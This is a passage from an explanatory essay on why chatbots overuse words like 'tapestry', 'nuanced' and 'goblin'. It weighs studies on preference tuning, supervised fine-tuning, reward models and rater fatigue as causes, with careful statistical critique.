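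Optimization could also exaggerate a preference too small to notice. In the example above, a 155-fold increase would take "tapestry" from 0.1% to 15.5% of completions. To cause this, raters would have to prefer the answer with "tapestry" 63% of the time if β is 0.1, but only 51% of the time if β is 0.01. Such a small preference could come from noise in the ratings or an error in the reward model, so different developers' models should end up with different tics. Paech and colleagues did find that overused phrases were similar within a model family and differed between families.

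Models may also learn tics from other models' text. If so, tics should appear during SFT, and competing models should share them. The four models that Hamilton and Mimno tested came from four developers but used nearly all of the same stock words. Rewards based on raters' preferences could also create a tic in one model that other models then copy.

### Do people prefer the overused words?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this directly. They began by finding words that a model used more after tuning. They gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had each version write the rest. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the tuned model's, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often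 than the base model did, and 813 of those were also significantly more frequent than in the original abstracts.

For the experiment, the tuned model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. The researchers discarded versions with notorious words such as "delve", because readers might have come to dislike those words. They scored the rest by how many overused words they contained, giving more weight to words whose use had risen most, and picked 30 pairs of similar length but with very different scores. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded inattentive participants, 4,039 choices remained.

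People chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time. A chi-square test makes this look reliable (p < 0.01), but it treats every choice as independent even though each person made up to 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. They report a highly significant result, but it only shows that the share is above zero. Based on the regression's figures, the share is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.3% to 55.5%. The experiment is therefore consistent with either a slight preference for the overused words or no preference.

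If the true figure is 52.4%, training could still turn it into a large effect. It corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.1. In the exact solution for preference tuning, β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. A β of 0.1 would make texts rich in these words 2.6 times as common relative to texts with few of them, and a β of 0.02 would make them about 120 times as common. A preference this small could therefore explain the more than 80-fold rise in "nuanced" by itself only if the penalty was weak.

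"Nuanced" fits badly for another reason. Its use rose more than any other word's, but people chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and suggest that the word may have stood out. The participants may already have seen it in many chatbot answers, so they could have reacted differently from the raters whose choices trained the model.

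The comparison of base and tuned models also can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of SFT. Juzek and Ward consider preference tuning the more likely cause because nobody had shown that SFT leads to overuse, but that lack of evidence is a weak reason to rule out SFT. The two versions in each pair may also have differed in sentence structure or other features that accompany the words.

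### Where in training the style appears

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which tuned models begin to sound like chatbots. They had base models and their tuned versions continue the same human texts. Pangram, a commercial program that tries to identify machine writing, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. Some of this gap came from the chat format, but when the researchers gave three pairs of models the same raw text, Pangram still flagged the tuned versions 31 to 90 percentage points more often.

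The tuned models' text also shared shorter runs of words with a large collection of writing from before 2023. Tuning apparently moves prose away from the exact phrases people have used, even though a language model can easily predict the result.

Anand and colleagues reduced the style without retraining. They averaged each model's internal activity as it wrote, subtracted the base model's average from the tuned model's, and removed the resulting direction from the tuned model's activity during writing. In seven of 11 models, the share of text that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. In a check on four models, removing random directions lowered it by at most 1.6 points. The altered text was often more direct and had less rhetorical structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, rated it less fluent and relevant than ordinary tuned text but better than base text, so the direction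 contributes to the quality of tuned prose as well as its style.

The method hardly affected Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, so the style may not have the same internal form in every model. Anand and colleagues also can't say which part of the tuning introduced it. It could have been the SFT examples, the preference training, safety rules or the chat template.

Hamilton and Mimno could trace a tic to particular examples because OLMo 3's training data are public. "Elias" appears 2.7 times per million words in the novels, 52.7 times in the stories OLMo 3 was trained on after its initial training, and 2,428 times in the generated stories. The name is about 20 times as common in the training stories as in the novels, and about 46 times as common in the generated stories as in the training stories. But the figure for generated stories covers all four models, which were answering requests that didn't specify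 a subject. If most training stories answer more specific requests, the few that don't could have a disproportionate influence on what a model writes without a given subject.

The researchers also selected 11 stock words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", and counted the training stories that contained at least one.

| Stage | Stories | Share with a stock word |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
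| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The higher share in the DPO data doesn't show that raters like lighthouses. The researchers counted only the accepted answer in each pair. If the rejected answers contained lighthouses just as often, the pairs would have given no training signal in favor of lighthouses. OLMo 3's preference pairs also aren't ordinary human ratings. Because the SFT set is much larger, it still contains about two-thirds of the stories with stock words.

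Hamilton and Mimno suggest that a lonely lighthouse keeper may instead be what remains when developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which many of the other training stories involve. In that case, the training would have favored Elias only by discouraging the alternatives, even if nobody liked him much.

### A tic traced to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that later models mentioned goblins and gremlins even more. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

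OpenAI had used a separate reward to train the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but used creature words more than its predecessor. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

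This is good evidence that a reward can create a tic and that reusing a model's output can help the tic persist. It is weaker evidence about raters, because OpenAI doesn't say that human comparisons produced the reward. The case also doesn't fit a preference for the familiar. The personality's instructions called for playful language, and a goblin is unexpected in an answer about software. The reward seems to have favored a small surprise, which became familiar as training repeated it.

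### Are the tics part of good writing?

If raters choose tics because tics improve prose, removing them should make the prose worse. Paech and colleagues tried several ways of removing tics from Gemma 3 12B's writing. One is a program that checks for listed phrases as the model writes. When one appears, the program returns to the start of the phrase, lowers the probability of its first token and samples again. This removed all the listed phrases, and GPT-5 scored the writing slightly higher than before.

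The researchers also trained the model on single tokens, for example to prefer "Nadia" or "Freya" over "Elara" when naming a princess. The listed phrases then appeared 83% to 92% less often, and quality stayed within 1% of the original. Ordinary DPO on the same choices removed 80% to 82% of the phrases but lowered the quality score by 6 to 15 points.

These tics seem to contribute little to quality, at least by GPT-5's scores. But the scoring guide penalized repetition, which favors text without tics. The result also applies more to stock phrases than to grammar. A writer can replace "Elara" without touching the rest of the sentence, but replacing every participial clause would change how the whole passage reads.

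### Reading a phrase once and reading it every day

OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and that the habit became hard to miss only over several generations of models. Raters and users may be at different points on the inverted U of exposure. Training widens the gap, because raters judge a phrase before it becomes common and users see it afterwards. If "tapestry" were as frequent in everyday answers as in GPT-4o's continuations, someone who read ten answers a day would see it in about 16 answers a week.

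This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied how often people had seen a tic before judging it. The result for "nuanced" is in the expected direction, but it comes from an unplanned comparison. The decline of "delve" fits too, but it could also have happened because authors were embarrassed to use the word or because developers filtered it out.

Professional raters complicate this account because they compare answers all day and may see a tic more often than any user does. But a rater can choose against the tic only when one answer has it and the other doesn't. If the tic appears in 95% of a model's answers, fewer than 10% of pairs of its answers will differ in this way.

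Rater fatigue could also explain why tics change. As raters tire of one phrase, they may begin to prefer another they have seen less often, and training would then make the new phrase common. Researchers could test this by having some people read chatbot answers for several weeks before they compare texts. If fatigue drives the change, these people should reject the tics in those answers more often than newcomers do, but still like phrases that are new to them.
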